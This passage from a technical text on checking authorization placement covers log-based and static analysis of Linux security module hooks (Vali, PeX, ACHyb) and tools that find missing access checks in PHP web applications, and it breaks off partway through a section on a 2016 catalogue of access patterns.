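The tool, Vali, consists of a modified kernel and programs that analyze its log. The log records the start, end, and arguments of each system call, each function entry and exit, each authorization, and each controlled operation. As in the CQUAL study, a controlled operation is any access to a field of a protected structure, such as a file or an inode.

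Authorizations were the easiest to capture. LSM already calls a loadable module at every hook, so the team wrote a module that logs each call. To capture controlled operations, they modified GCC to insert a call to a logging function before every expression that accesses a protected field. They recorded function entries and exits with a standard GCC option, and marked system calls with breakpoints where execution enters and leaves the kernel.

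An authorization covers an operation only if both involve the same object and occur in the same system call. The kernel handles several system calls at once, so Vali labels each record with the call it belongs to. It identifies an inode by its device and inode number, and a process by its process ID. The log thus identifies the actual object, while source code shows only a variable that refers to it.

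The instrumentation lengthened a benchmark run from 3 minutes 4 seconds to 3 minutes 24 seconds, which is acceptable for a test kernel. A bigger problem was that the log grew faster than the disk could store it, so the team recorded only one system call in 20. Also, when code stores the address of a field and later writes through that address, the instrumentation added by the modified compiler logs a read but may not log the write. The team detected these cases at compile time and planned to handle them separately.

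### Which differences count as errors

Two runs of the same code may legitimately require different checks. For example, opening a file for writing needs a different permission from opening it for reading. Edwards and colleagues therefore define an event as a system call together with its inputs, and expect checks to be consistent within an event.

Let x and y be two executions of controlled operations. Let op(x) be the operation, meaning a particular access at a particular place in the code, let event(x) be the event in which it ran, and let A(x) be the set of authorizations it requires, which the tool estimates from those it observed. The path-insensitivity invariant is

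> for all x and y, if op(x) = op(y) and event(x) = event(y), then A(x) = A(y).

An operation must get the same checks no matter which route the kernel takes to reach it. A second invariant requires any two operations within a single function that access the same field in the same way to have the same authorizations. Edwards and colleagues treat any violation of either invariant as an anomaly.

Other differences need interpretation. To organize them, the team put the attributes of an operation in a fixed order, from the broadest to the narrowest:

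| Attribute | Operations that should have the same authorizations |
|---|---|
| System call | All operations in the call |
| Inputs | All operations in the call when its inputs are the same |
| Data type | All operations on objects of the same type |
| Object | All operations on the same object |
| Member | All accesses of the same kind to the same field of a type |
| Function | All such accesses within one function |
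| Place in the function | The same operation at one place in the code |
| Path | The same operation, reached by one path |

If authorizations don't depend on one attribute, they don't depend on any attribute below it either, so the analysis starts with the highest attribute. If every operation in a system call has the same authorizations, the operations form one class. Otherwise, the tool splits them by the next attribute and tests each group again, until every group has uniform authorizations. It then merges classes at the same level that have the same authorizations. A person has to decide whether each class's authorizations are correct, which was practical for the file system because it had few enough classes.

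### Sorting the operations in a read

The operations in the system call `read`, for example, don't all have the same authorizations, so the tool splits them by data type. Every operation on an open file follows a check for read permission, so these operations form one class. Operations on superblocks and on the current task form another class, which has no authorizations.

The check covers only some of the inodes, so the tool has to separate them by object. One inode belongs to the file the program is reading. The hook receives the open file, not the inode, but the check is meant to cover both, so the team marked this inode as authorized too. The other inode belongs to the directory that contains the file, and no check covers it. The kernel reads one of this inode's fields to decide whether to send a signal reporting the read.

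Edwards and colleagues judged this access harmless because the kernel sends the notification only if it has authorized the read. They concluded that the check on the file could also count for the directory inode, the task and the superblock. With those additions, all the operations in `read` would form a single class.

Each such decision makes the next log easier to analyze, but it can also hide a missing check, as the list of "safe" functions could in the CQUAL study. An analyst who wrongly assumes that a check on one object also covers a related one removes the difference that would have revealed the missing check.

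### Five anomalies in Linux 2.4.16

The team applied the tool to Linux 2.4.16 with the LSM changes of December 10, 2001, which inserted 216 hooks. To generate activity, they ran three copies of the benchmark suite LMBench, a vulnerability scanner, a kernel compilation, some ordinary work, and test programs they wrote as they grew suspicious of particular results. They analyzed the file system in detail and made a first pass over the code for tasks.

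Three of the flaws they found concerned the owner of an open file, the process that receives signals about activity on it. A program normally sets the owner with one command of the system call `fcntl`, and a dedicated hook checks whether it may. The team found that other commands changed the same record without that check:

- Removing a lease from a file reset its owner to zero.
- A request to a virtual network device let a process make itself the device's owner.
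- Another `fcntl` command changed which signal the owner would receive.

Neither invariant covers the first of these. The command is one of the inputs to `fcntl`, so setting an owner and removing a lease are different events, and the two writes are in different functions. The clue to the error was that two classes with different authorizations wrote to the same field. In *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Ottawa Linux Symposium, June 2002), Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards report finding the error while trying to write a rule that separated the variants of `fcntl`. The tool showed the difference in authorizations, but someone who knew the kernel had to recognize that it mattered.

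The fourth flaw was in the code for tasks. Linux keeps some old system calls for programs that store user and group numbers in 16 bits. Most of them convert the numbers to 32 bits and call the current version, which contains a hook. But `setgroups16` takes an array, which is easier to leave unconverted, so it changed the process's groups directly and bypassed the hook in `setgroups`. The standard C library had no function for calling `setgroups16`, so the team wrote an assembly program to demonstrate the flaw.

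Developers have since found similar gaps. In *mm*, Han fixed one in `remap_file_pages`, a little-used system call that called an internal mapping function directly and skipped the hook that guards ordinary mapping. An attacker could use it to bypass an SELinux rule against memory that is both writable and executable.

The LSM developers fixed all four flaws. Edwards and colleagues mention only the three in the file system in their summary, while Jaeger and colleagues count five anomalies and four fixes. The fifth anomaly was the memory-mapped read that CQUAL also reported. The developers debated it and decided that a file needing a check on every read must not be memory-mapped.

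SELinux policies had no specific way to enforce that decision until Smalley (2017) added a separate permission for mapping a file. A policy can now forbid mapping for files whose security labels may change while programs are using them. Smalley did not consider this a complete solution, since a system call that has already passed its check may still be transferring data when the label changes. Checks on mapping still had errors in March 2026, when *Fix incorrect overlayfs mmap() and mprotect() LSM access controls* (Moore, 2026) proposed new hooks to correct them for overlayfs, a file system that combines directories from several others.

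### When a missing check looks consistent

The premise held up reasonably well for the file system, where the team found few anomalies and most were real errors. However, the path-insensitivity invariant cannot detect a check that is missing every time, because it still holds when A(x) is empty for every execution of an operation. Complete mediation instead requires A(x) to contain at least one check.

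Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that some authorizations "could be missing entirely for all runs". They expected people to notice these when reading the classes, because an unchecked operation appears in a class labeled "none". That works if the reader knows that the operation needs a check. In the `read` example, the class without authorizations contained only harmless operations, and a reader who has accepted several such classes may also accept one containing an operation that needs a check.

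In 2002 a hook protected `setgroups`, which is why its 16-bit version stood out. Later, LSM had no way to filter `setgroups`, although the related calls for changing user and group IDs had hooks. Morton added a hook for it in *security*. While the hook was missing, comparing recorded `setgroups` calls with each other would have shown nothing wrong.

Checks may also be missing more often than they are inconsistent. In *Techniques to Identify Bugs in Authorization*, Capobianco, Petracca and colleagues (2017) applied a different technique to the test suite of OpenMRS, a medical records system. They found 29 cases with no authorization and only one in which the permissions differed from those for similar code. Some of the 29 may not be vulnerabilities, and comparison could still expose those for which a similar operation elsewhere has a check. Even so, it is safer to assume that most checks are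 in place in a kernel where experts have placed each hook individually than in software in general.

Test coverage is another limit. LMBench runs only about 20% of the kernel's code, and the log covers only operations that ran. To reveal an inconsistency, the tests must reach an operation both with the check and without it. If they take only the route that has the check, the operation looks properly authorized.

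Sampling makes this worse for rare paths. Edwards and colleagues noticed no loss of relevant information, because benchmarks repeat the same calls many times. But if each system call has an independent one-in-20 chance of entering the log, a path that runs 14 times has only about an even chance of appearing, and it must run 59 times to have a 95% chance. Jaeger and colleagues wanted to control which events the tool kept so that it would not lose the rarer ones.

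Some flaws, such as the file-locking flaw that CQUAL found, stay hidden even when the relevant code runs and is logged. A benign benchmark never swaps the file between the two lookups, so the log correctly records a check on the object that the kernel then locks. To expose the flaw, a test program would have to swap the file at the right moment, and its author would already have to suspect the double lookup.

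The small agent runtime described earlier would produce both kinds of result. If the tests used both tools, a log of its file writes would show some writes that follow a check of `write_file` and others that follow only a check of `save_page`. Resource reads through `attach` would look consistent because the runtime never checks them.

### Combining the log with the type checker

Jaeger and colleagues proposed using the two methods in turn, so that each would supply what the other lacked:

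1. Run CQUAL with its simple distinction between checked and unchecked objects. In the general layer of the Linux file system, this left about 30 of 250 controlled variables with type errors. Analysts discard the errors they can explain and write programs that try to exploit the rest.
2. Run those programs and the benchmarks on the instrumented kernel. The log shows whether the exploits work and which authorizations each operation normally gets.
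3. Give those authorizations to CQUAL as requirements and analyze the source code again, including code that the benchmarks never reached.
4. Turn any new warnings into exploit programs and repeat the runtime analysis.

This arrangement deals with several of the problems above. CQUAL can report an object that never gets any check, even if the log looks consistent. It can also direct a tester to problems like the double lookup, which benign programs would not reveal. The log, in turn, provides CQUAL with the requirement that changing a file's owner takes two checks, which the simple distinction between checked and unchecked can't express.

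The combined method can still miss an error when an object always gets one check but never gets a second one that it needs. CQUAL's first pass accepts the object because something has checked it. The log contains no inconsistency, so the second check never becomes a requirement, and the second pass accepts the object too. If the benchmarks had exercised only the `fcntl` commands that omit the ownership check, the method could have missed that error.

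The third step also had practical difficulties. CQUAL attached requirements to whole functions, but the function that modifies a lease needs the ownership check only when it removes one. An analyst had to mark such cases by hand, for example by inserting a call to a dummy function that required both checks. Jaeger and colleagues had not finished the scripts for transferring requirements from the log to the source code when they wrote their paper.

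Their larger aim was to let kernel developers repeat the analysis after every change. The static part added about ten minutes to a kernel build. For the runtime part, Vali compared the classes from the old and new kernels, ignoring line numbers so that minor edits would not trigger a warning. A new operation in an existing class needed only a quick look. Developers needed to review any new class, and any operation that had moved to a different class, because someone might have moved or removed a check.

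Linux soon provided an example of the errors they had in mind. Smalley (2003), in *Restore LSM hook calls to setpriority and setpgid*, reported that two system calls had gained hooks in kernel version 2.5.27 and lost them by 2.5.37 because of unrelated changes. His patch to restore them was for version 2.5.58. Comparing the classes before and after the changes would have shown the missing authorizations, if the benchmarks made those two calls.

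*Consistency analysis of authorization hook placement in the Linux security modules framework* (Jaeger, Edwards and Zhang, 2004), the group's journal article, restates the rule in terms of events. Whenever an operation runs as part of a given event, a particular set of hooks must have mediated it. The approach would be impractical if too many events affected consistency, but the article reports that the number is manageable. It also describes a version that uses static analysis, which can compare paths that no benchmark has run but still can't find an inconsistency where every path lacks the same check.

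## Searching the whole Linux kernel for missing permission checks

The CQUAL study covered only four subsystems of Linux. *PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019), by a different group, searched the whole kernel. It used Linux 4.18.5, which has 15.8 million lines of code, about 247,000 functions and about 115,000 indirect call sites when every compatible option is on. The researchers reported 36 errors to the kernel's developers, who confirmed 14.

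The PeX tool covers LSM hooks and two older kinds of check, ordinary file permissions and capabilities. File permissions depend on a file's owner and group. Capabilities divide the powers of root, the administrator's account, into 38 separate permissions, but 451 of the kernel's 1,167 capability checks test for the same one, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`.

Android's documentation names the permission that a sensitive function requires, but no document does this for Linux. PeX therefore infers the requirements from the kernel's own code, in four steps:

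1. Work out which functions each indirect call can reach, and build a graph of the program.
2. Start from a list of known permission checks and find the functions that wrap them.
3. Infer which functions need protection from the places where a check already protects them.
4. Search every path from a system call to each of those functions, and report the paths that lack the expected check.

### Resolving indirect calls

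Most of the kernel's indirect calls go through structures that hold function pointers, such as the table in which the kernel looks up a file system's `unlink` function. Another example, in simplified form:

```c
struct file_operations ext4_table = {
    .write_iter = ext4_file_write_iter,   /* writes to an ext4 disk */
    .read_iter  = ext4_file_read_iter,    /* reads from one */
};

file->f_op->write_iter(request, data);    /* which function runs? */
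```

The last line calls whichever function the file's file system has stored in `write_iter`. That function is `ext4_file_write_iter` for a file on an ext4 disk and a different one for a file on a network drive.

The simplest way to resolve such a call is to treat every function with matching argument and return types as a possible target. This should include every real target, but it adds many impossible ones. The read and write functions above have the same type, so the graph gets an edge from the write call to a function that reads. On the full kernel, type matching gave each indirect call an average of 81,000 targets.

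More precise methods follow values through the program to see which functions a pointer could point to. Zhang, Shen and colleagues ran SVF, a leading tool of this kind, on the whole kernel, and it ran out of memory on a machine with 256 GB. K-Miner, an earlier kernel analysis tool, avoids this problem by running SVF separately on the code that each system call can reach. But the code that sets a function pointer is often outside that code, and K-Miner's approach resolved only 1% of the indirect calls in the default configuration.

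PeX's own method, KIRIN, uses the structures. About 95% of the kernel's indirect calls go through one, and the compiler's intermediate code usually records the structure's type and the field's position. KIRIN first lists, for each field of each structure type, every function that any kernel code stores there. At an indirect call, it looks up the type and field and adds an edge to each function on the list. The call to `write_iter` gets edges to the write functions of all file systems and to none of the read functions.

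This needed one change to the kernel's source. A common macro, `container_of`, calculates the address of a structure from the address of one of its members, and this arithmetic loses the type information. The team rewrote the macro to preserve it.

The dispatcher in the small agent runtime is a simpler case of the same problem. An analysis can resolve `TOOLS[call.name]` by listing every function added to `TOOLS`, including those registered when a new MCP server connects.

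### From known checks to unprotected paths

The kernel function `ns_capable` checks a capability by passing the request to another function, which passes it to `security_capable`, which performs the check. An analysis that doesn't recognize one of these wrappers will treat the code it guards as unchecked. To find the wrappers, PeX started with 196 known checks. From each, it followed the calls that pass on one of the check's arguments until it reached the basic check. It then worked back up to every function that passes an argument down to that basic check, which added 88 functions to the list.

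PeX next takes each call to a permission check and collects the functions whose calls that check dominates. It labels these functions privileged and assumes that they need the check everywhere, even if it dominates a call to them in only one place. This rule also captures harmless functions, because code that has passed a check may allocate memory and copy a string before it does anything sensitive. The team filtered out kernel library functions that obviously need no protection, which shortened the list from 15,316 to 14,042.

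Finally, PeX searches backward from each privileged function to the system calls. It reports a missing check if a path has no permission check, an inconsistent check if the path has a different one, and a redundant check if the same one runs more than once. It skips code that only interrupt handlers or kernel threads run, since user programs can't call it directly.

PeX checks the order of calls but not which objects they act on, so it has no rule that would flag the double lookup CQUAL found in the file-locking code.

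### The errors that PeX found

PeX produced 2,088 warnings, each grouping the suspicious paths to one privileged function. The researchers decided by hand whether each function really gives access to something sensitive. They reported the 36 cases they were most sure of, and suspected they had missed others because they didn't know the code as well as its developers. Of the 14 confirmed errors, 12 were missing or inconsistent checks and two were redundant checks.

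One missing check was in the kernel's random number generator, on which cryptographic software depends. The generator keeps a pool of unpredictable data and an estimate of how much randomness it contains. A program normally needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` to raise this estimate through the function `credit_entropy_bits`. PeX found that a program could also reach this function, without the check, by writing to an input device. The report led to a discussion among developers, including Torvalds.

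Another error involved symbolic links in the XFS file system. The ordinary system call for reading a link's target runs an LSM hook just before it calls `vfs_readlink`. XFS also lets programs read a link through `ioctl`, a general system call for special requests. That route runs the hook for `ioctl` but not the one for reading links. SELinux controls the two permissions separately, so a program with permission only for `ioctl` could read links against the policy.

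This is similar to an agent tool that can produce another tool's effect. The kernel ran a permission check before the operation, but the check was for a different permission.

### What missing and extra edges do to the result

To find out how much the call graph mattered, Zhang, Shen and colleagues repeated the analysis with the other two ways of resolving indirect calls. The table shows the results for the default configuration, which builds a smaller kernel with 2.4 million lines of code and about 20,000 indirect call sites.

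| Method | Indirect calls resolved | Average targets per resolved call | Time to resolve calls | Warnings | Errors found, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIRIN | 86% | 3.6 | 1 minute | 1,135 | 21 |
| Type matching | 100% | about 10,000 | 1 minute | 1,885 | 21 |
| K-Miner style | 1% | 3.6 | 9,869 minutes | 491 | 6 |

The K-Miner style took almost a week to run and missed 15 of the 21 errors. A missing edge hides errors in two ways. If an unchecked path runs through a call that the analysis can't resolve, the path isn't in the graph, so PeX never examines it. PeX may also need the missing edge to identify a function that needs protection. For example, the kernel reaches `ecryptfs_setxattr`, which changes the attributes of an encrypted file, through indirect calls. KIRIN's edges allowed PeX to recognize this function as privileged and find that it lacked a check. In the agent runtime,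 an analysis that couldn't resolve the lookup in `TOOLS` would stop at the dispatcher. It would find no path to the file write, so it couldn't detect a missing check there.

Extra edges create impossible paths, which produce false positives when they bypass a check. Type matching produced 66% more warnings than KIRIN on the default configuration, and three times as many for ordinary file permissions.

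On the full kernel, the extra edges also caused missed errors. They created so many paths that the search had reported only 19 of the 36 errors when it reached the team's 12-hour limit. The K-Miner style had not finished resolving calls by then and reported none. Extra edges can also affect which calls PeX identifies as sensitive. If an impossible path enters a function without passing a check, the check no longer dominates the calls inside that function, and PeX may miss them.

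KIRIN's perfect score in the table is less impressive than it looks, because it was scored against errors that PeX had found using KIRIN, so the comparison couldn't reveal any error that PeX missed because of KIRIN. KIRIN also left 8% of the indirect calls in the full kernel unresolved, or about 9,000 call sites, and any path through one of them is missing from the graph. Zhang, Shen and colleagues describe their detection as sound, but it could be sound only if none of those calls mattered.

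### Getting from 2,088 warnings to 76

Part of the noise came from PeX's list of checks. *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the original team and three new authors, found that 84% to 90% of the wrappers PeX added in the default configuration were not permission checks. Of the 190 LSM hooks in the hand-made starting list, 14 were not checks in that configuration, and eight real checks were missing from the list.

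An automatic search replaced the list. Kernel code refers to capabilities and file permissions by constants whose names begin with `CAP_` or `MAY_`, so a function that receives or compares one of these is probably a check. All LSM hooks use one central data structure, so the search can find every hook by following that structure's uses. The number of warnings fell only to 1,879, but the new version found nine more errors, bringing the total to 45 reports, of which developers confirmed 17.

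Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) cut the number of warnings much further on the same kernel with ACHyb, a tool that combines static analysis with running the kernel. They first narrowed the set of privileged functions by following data as well as the order of calls. To compare the two tools' lists, they randomly sampled 400 functions from each and judged by hand which ones needed protection.

| | PeX | ACHyb |
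|---|---|---|
| Permission checks identified | 284 | 298 |
| Functions listed as privileged | 14,042 | 3,423 |
| Share of sampled functions that were privileged | 8% | 83% |
| Warnings | 2,088 | 76 |
| Flaws | 14 | 22 |

If the samples are typical, about 1,100 functions on PeX's list really needed protection, compared with about 2,800 on ACHyb's. PeX's design allowed a long list in order to avoid false negatives, but ACHyb's list was more complete at a quarter of the length.

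ACHyb's static analysis looks only inside functions that call a privileged function. It considers a path suspicious if the path has no check. It also considers a path suspicious if the program could continue along it after a refusal. To test this, ACHyb collects the branch conditions C₁, …, Cₖ on the path and the decisions d₁, …, dₘ of the checks on it, and asks a constraint solver whether

> C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₖ ∧ (d₁ = denied) ∧ … ∧ (dₘ = denied)

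can be true. If it can, the code may reach the operation even though every check has refused. CQUAL, as the 2002 study used it, and PeX both accept a program that calls the guard and ignores the answer, but this test can catch it. It does not catch an operation that needs two checks and goes ahead when only one of them allows it, because the formula requires all of them to refuse.

Analyzing one function at a time is fast, but it produces a false positive whenever an earlier function has already made the check. ACHyb therefore inserts a test into the kernel just before the privileged call on each suspicious path, then runs a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs to find errors. The fuzzer, based on Google's Syzkaller, makes sequences of system calls and varies the ones that reach new code. If execution reaches an inserted test and the permission is missing or denied, ACHyb issues a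 warning. This reduced 227 suspicious paths to 76 warnings.

The result depends heavily on the fuzzer's seeds, the sample programs it starts from. With ordinary seeds, the fuzzer triggered only 15% of the inserted tests, and seeds from an earlier selection method improved this by less than five percent. Hu and colleagues grouped similar sample programs and drew seeds from the groups, which raised the share to over 30%. About two-thirds of the suspicious paths still produced no warning. Some of these paths can never run, while others may require a sequence of calls that the fuzzer never made. ACHyb treats both the same way, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause false negatives.

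The flaws in the table are also counted differently for each tool. PeX's 14 are those that developers confirmed, while ACHyb's 22 include seven new flaws, of which developers had confirmed two. Counting every flaw that PeX's researchers considered real would raise its figure to 36 in 2,088 warnings, but ACHyb would still have far fewer false positives.

### When developers reject a report

Kernel developers took no action on 22 of PeX's first 36 reports. According to Zhang, Shen and colleagues, the developers left nine unfixed because they did not believe anyone could exploit them. In other cases, the developers disagreed about what the check was for.

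PeX found that the kernel called the `security_kernel_read_file` hook before some file reads, but not before the reads that load an ordinary program. The developers replied that the hook was only for firmware and kernel modules. The researchers had found no documentation of this rule and pointed to a part of the kernel that used the hook for other files. They suggested renaming the hook.

Two more reports concerned the function that changes which program file is recorded as the one a process is running. One path to it requires `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE` and another requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. PeX flagged this as an inconsistency, but the developers said each requirement was right for its context. Eight of the rejected reports concerned hooks on network connections, including those in `kernel_bind` and `kernel_connect`. Kernel code uses these two functions for its own connections, so a hook that checks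 what a user's process may do is probably of little use there.

The developers also disagreed among themselves. Some thought it was enough that the XFS route for reading links requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, while others wanted the LSM hook as well. Zhang, Shen and colleagues sided with the second group because LSM is supposed to limit the damage a compromised process can do even if it runs as root.

A rejection doesn't prove that a report was wrong. One of the 22 identified the exploitable gap in `remap_file_pages` that Han later closed. The status of a report can also be unclear. Hu and colleagues list a missing capability check in `_extract_crng`, another function of the random number generator, as confirmed, while Zhou and colleagues list it as ignored.

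For an agent runtime, the equivalent dispute would be whether tool calls that the runtime makes for its own housekeeping need to pass the guard. A developer who writes down the answer before running an analysis can later tell whether a warning is wrong or just inconvenient.

### Functions that no check protects

PeX and ACHyb both use existing checks to infer which functions need protection. PeX lists a function only if a check dominates a call to it somewhere in the kernel. If developers left the check out on every path to a function, PeX doesn't list it and so doesn't search any of those paths. The log-based method had the same limitation, and it also depended on test coverage, which searching the whole kernel avoids.

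Applied to the agent runtime, PeX's method would find that the guard dominates the call to `dispatch` in `run_turn`, infer that `dispatch` needs the guard, and report `resume`, which calls `dispatch` without it. It would not report `attach`, because no code checks resource reads.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think developers are unlikely to leave a privileged function without any check, especially in recent kernels. A 2017 study gives some reason to doubt this.

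In *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux*, Georget, Jaume and colleagues (2017) wanted to use LSM to track where data goes. A tracker labels each file, pipe or message queue with the origin of its contents and updates the labels whenever data moves. It detects a movement only if a hook runs, so every path that moves data must include a hook. The researchers therefore started from system calls that move data, not from existing checks.

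For each system call, the researchers marked the instructions that move data, using clues such as locks and calls through function pointers. A plug-in for the GCC compiler then traced paths back from these instructions and set aside those with a hook. A constraint solver tested whether the program could follow any of the remaining paths. Loops would have made the number of paths infinite, so the plug-in examined only paths without repetitions and discarded any information about variables that a loop changes. Complete mediation holds for a system call if every path without a hook is impossible.

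This was true of 31 of the 38 system calls for which they give results, including `read` and `write`, although for three of the 31 the team had to judge that a possible path didn't really move data. Four other calls had a possible path or a type of transfer without a hook, including `splice`, which has no hook when it moves data from one pipe to another. The last three had no hooks: `tee`, which copies data between pipes, and the two calls that send and receive messages in POSIX message queues. None of these seven appears among PeX's 36 reports or the 45 in the later version.

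Linux has an older kind of message queue, System V, with hooks on both sending and receiving. Smalley explained in *Posix Message Queues* (2005) that POSIX queues differ because they joined the kernel after LSM did, and LSM's designers had not considered them. Georget proposed the missing hooks in 2016, and *why are there no lsm hooks in the posix ipc apis* (2016) reproduces Smalley's reply. A program opens a POSIX queue much as it opens a file, so the checks on files already apply then. Checking each later message would mainly help if permissions changed while the queue was open. Smalley was not opposed to the hooks, but said the problem "just hasn't been a major concern to date".

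The hooks are still absent in version 6.19 of the Linux kernel. The function that sends a message checks that the program opened the queue for writing, then sends the message without calling a security module. Four years after the study, CamFlow (2021), a project that tracks data flows, was maintaining its own patch to add the hooks.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the policy. If permissions never change while a queue is open, checking them at opening is enough for access control. But a module that tracks data needs to inspect each message, and it has no chance to inspect any of them.

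New features can also create unprotected functions. The developers of io_uring, an interface through which programs submit requests in batches, added a way to send commands directly to other parts of the kernel. A later kernel change added an LSM hook that let security modules inspect or reject these commands. Until then, a tool looking for LSM hooks had no example showing that the operation needed one. *New LSM hooks* (Schaufler, 2019) describes how this happens. Developers sometimes optimize a routine feature in a way that bypasses the usual hooks, and security module maintainers often hear about new hooks only afterward.

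More recent research still seems to depend on existing checks. *SoK* (2026), a September survey of research on kernel bugs, still cites PeX, alongside newer work such as a 2025 system in which a language model writes the rules for static analysis. *KubeCap* (2026) uses a language model to extract rules from Linux 5.4 about when a system call requires a capability, so that operators can give programs fewer privileges. A manual review found 77 of 97 rules valid. A language model can read conditions that are hard for older tools to handle, but these rules, too, describe checks programmers have already written.

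### Estimating how many flaws remain

When two searches cover the same ground, their overlap can suggest how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals. If one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are in both sets, the estimated total is

> N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The formula uses the flaws found by one search to test the other. ACHyb found all 14 flaws that PeX found. If it found the same share of all flaws, the total is 14 × 22 / 14 = 22. Taken literally, this means that ACHyb missed no flaws in Linux 4.18.5.

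The formula assumes that the searches are independent, so that a flaw one tool misses is no harder than any other for the second tool to find. The searches by PeX and ACHyb aren't independent, because ACHyb follows PeX's three main steps and both learn from existing checks. If the kernel also contained 20 flaws in functions that no check protects, neither tool would find them, so n₁, n₂ and m would stay the same. The estimate would still be 22, but the true number would be 42.

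Hu and colleagues' counting method also increased the overlap. They checked both tools' warnings for known errors but looked for new ones only in ACHyb's warnings, so they could not have counted a new error that appeared only in PeX's 2,088 warnings.

Later work on the same kernel has already shown that 22 was too low. Zhou and colleagues added three confirmed errors to PeX's original 14. ACHyb's 22 flaws consist of those 14, seven new ones that Hu and colleagues list by name, and one other. None of the three is among the seven, so at most one of them can be in ACHyb's total, which brings the number of known flaws to at least 24. (Both counts include a few redundant checks.)

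The seven system calls from the 2017 study don't belong in the same calculation, because that study examined an earlier kernel and was concerned with data flows. The comparison is still revealing, because the study started from a different idea of what needs protection and has no finding in common with PeX. With m = 0, the formula gives no finite estimate.

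## Finding missing authorization checks in web applications

PeX and ACHyb could work from a list of permission checks because kernel developers share a small set of functions for them. Web developers often write their own checks. *RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) shows three PHP applications that check authorization in different ways. One blog tests whether two constants exist, another calls a function named `isAdmin()`, and a site for trading domain names looks for a `member` entry in the visitor's session.

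The rules also differ within an application. A photo-sharing site may require an administrator to delete an account but let any member upload photos. A tool that requires the same check before every database write would report the uploads as errors.

Web applications also have many entry points. In a traditional PHP application, every file is one, because a visitor can request any file by its address:

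```php
/* index.php */
if (!$_SESSION['logged_in']) die;
include 'delete_post.php';

/* delete_post.php */
delete_post($_GET['post_id']);      /* no check of its own */
```

A visitor can bypass the check in `index.php` and delete a post by requesting `delete_post.php` directly. Newer frameworks send requests through a router, but a client can still address each registered handler directly, even if no page links to it.

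Few applications come with a written policy, so researchers have tried substitutes such as the file layout, the links that each kind of user sees, and a catalogue of common rules.

### Inferring roles from files

Son and colleagues built their tool, RoleCast, on two habits of PHP programmers. A failed check usually ends the program quickly, and the pages for administrators are usually in different files from the pages for ordinary users. The analysis has four phases:

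1. Find every query that inserts, updates or deletes data, each chain of calls that leads to it, and the branches that decide whether it runs. To pick out likely security checks, divide the length of the shortest route to the query by the length of the shortest route to an exit. Keep branches with a ratio of at least 100, or at least the median if none is above 100.
2. Sort the call chains into groups that approximate user roles.
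3. In each group, collect the variables that the remaining branches test, and keep those that appear in at least half of the chains. These are the group's security variables.
4. Report every chain that fails to test one of them. Also report files that write to the database without any check, and groups with a single chain, which has nothing to compare it with.

The second phase looks for files that contain likely checks and appear in at least 20% of the chains. One of these files claims all the chains that use it, the next claims those it uses from the remainder, and so on. The result depends on the order, so RoleCast tries every order and picks the grouping with the smallest value of

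> Σ |Fₖ ∩ Fₗ|, summed over all pairs of groups k < l,

where Fₖ is the set of files that group k uses. A good grouping therefore has few files in common between roles. No application had more than four candidate files, so there were at most 24 orders to try.

RoleCast found 13 previously unreported vulnerabilities across nine PHP applications and two written in JSP, a similar Java technology. It produced three false positives, but would have produced 34 without the grouping into roles. Four other reports concerned unprotected but fairly harmless writes, such as updates to a page counter.

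Eight of the 13 vulnerabilities were in the two JSP applications, which had almost no checks to learn from. In one of them, RoleCast found no candidate branches, and all three database writes were vulnerable. The kernel tools that infer sensitive functions from existing checks would have reported nothing there. RoleCast could report these writes because it takes its list of controlled operations from the database commands.

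Son and colleagues did not measure false negatives, since they had no complete list of the flaws in any application, but they name two causes. RoleCast ignores queries that only read data, because some of them, such as fetching a stored password at login, have to run before any check. It also records which variables a branch tests but not how, so a wrongly written check looks correct. Raising the threshold in the third phase from 50% to 90% also made the tool miss all three flaws in the domain-trading site.

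### Comparing the pages that each role can reach

Also in 2011, Sun, Xu and Su inferred the intended policy from the links on a site's pages (*Static Detection of Access Control Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*). Developers usually hide a link from people who should not follow it, so if administrators see a link to `user_add.php` and ordinary users don't, the page is probably for administrators only.

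The developer supplies a specification of at most ten lines, giving the pages where a visit can start and the values that identify each role, such as `$_SESSION["admin"]` being true for administrators. The tool then builds a map of the site for each role. For each page, it works out what HTML the PHP code could produce, using a constraint solver to discard branches that the role can't take. It extracts the links, adds the linked pages to its list and continues until the list is empty. If N(admin) and N(user) are the resulting sets of pages, the privileged pages are

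> N(admin) \ N(user),

the pages that only the administrator's links reach. Finally, the tool analyzes each privileged page as if an ordinary user had requested it directly. If the description of the possible HTML has the same size for both roles, and the redirects are also the same, the tool reports the page as vulnerable. A difference suggests that the ordinary user got an error message or a login form.

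Sun and colleagues tested seven PHP applications, two of them in both a vulnerable and a corrected version. Their tool found eight vulnerabilities, four of them new, with two false positives, and classified the other 119 privileged pages as guarded. One flaw was in AWCM, a content management system in which `control/common.php` contained the access check and the similarly named `common.php` did not. Forty-six administrator pages had a working check, but the database backup page included `common.php` instead and displayed the whole database to anyone who requested the page. RoleCast would miss this kind of flaw because it considers only writes.

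Sun and colleagues acknowledge false negatives but did not count them. The maps covered 79% to 100% of each application's pages, and pages were missing mainly because the tool missed links created by JavaScript. The method also fails if a privileged page has a link that everyone can see. This happened with a calendar application's installation page, so the researchers added that page to the list of privileged pages by hand, and it was one of the eight vulnerabilities. Because the method compares a more privileged role with a less privileged one, it also can't detect that one ordinary user can edit another's data.

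Another source of false negatives is the treatment of redirects. Sun and colleagues illustrate their analysis with code similar to this:

```php
if (!$_SESSION['validUser']) {
    header('Location: login.php');   /* send the visitor elsewhere */
}
sensitive_operation();
```

Their tool stops exploring the path at the redirect and treats the operation as protected. But PHP's `header` function only sends an instruction to the browser. Without an `exit` after it, the program continues and performs the operation while the visitor's browser loads the login page. This flaw, called execution after redirect, is a case of mediation without enforcement, because the check runs but doesn't stop the operation. *Fear the EAR* (Doupé, Boe and colleagues, 2011) studied it in the same year.

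### A catalogue of acceptable access

In 2016, Near and Jackson, in *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications*, tried a more direct substitute for a policy. They wrote down seven patterns that cover most of what web applications normally allow:

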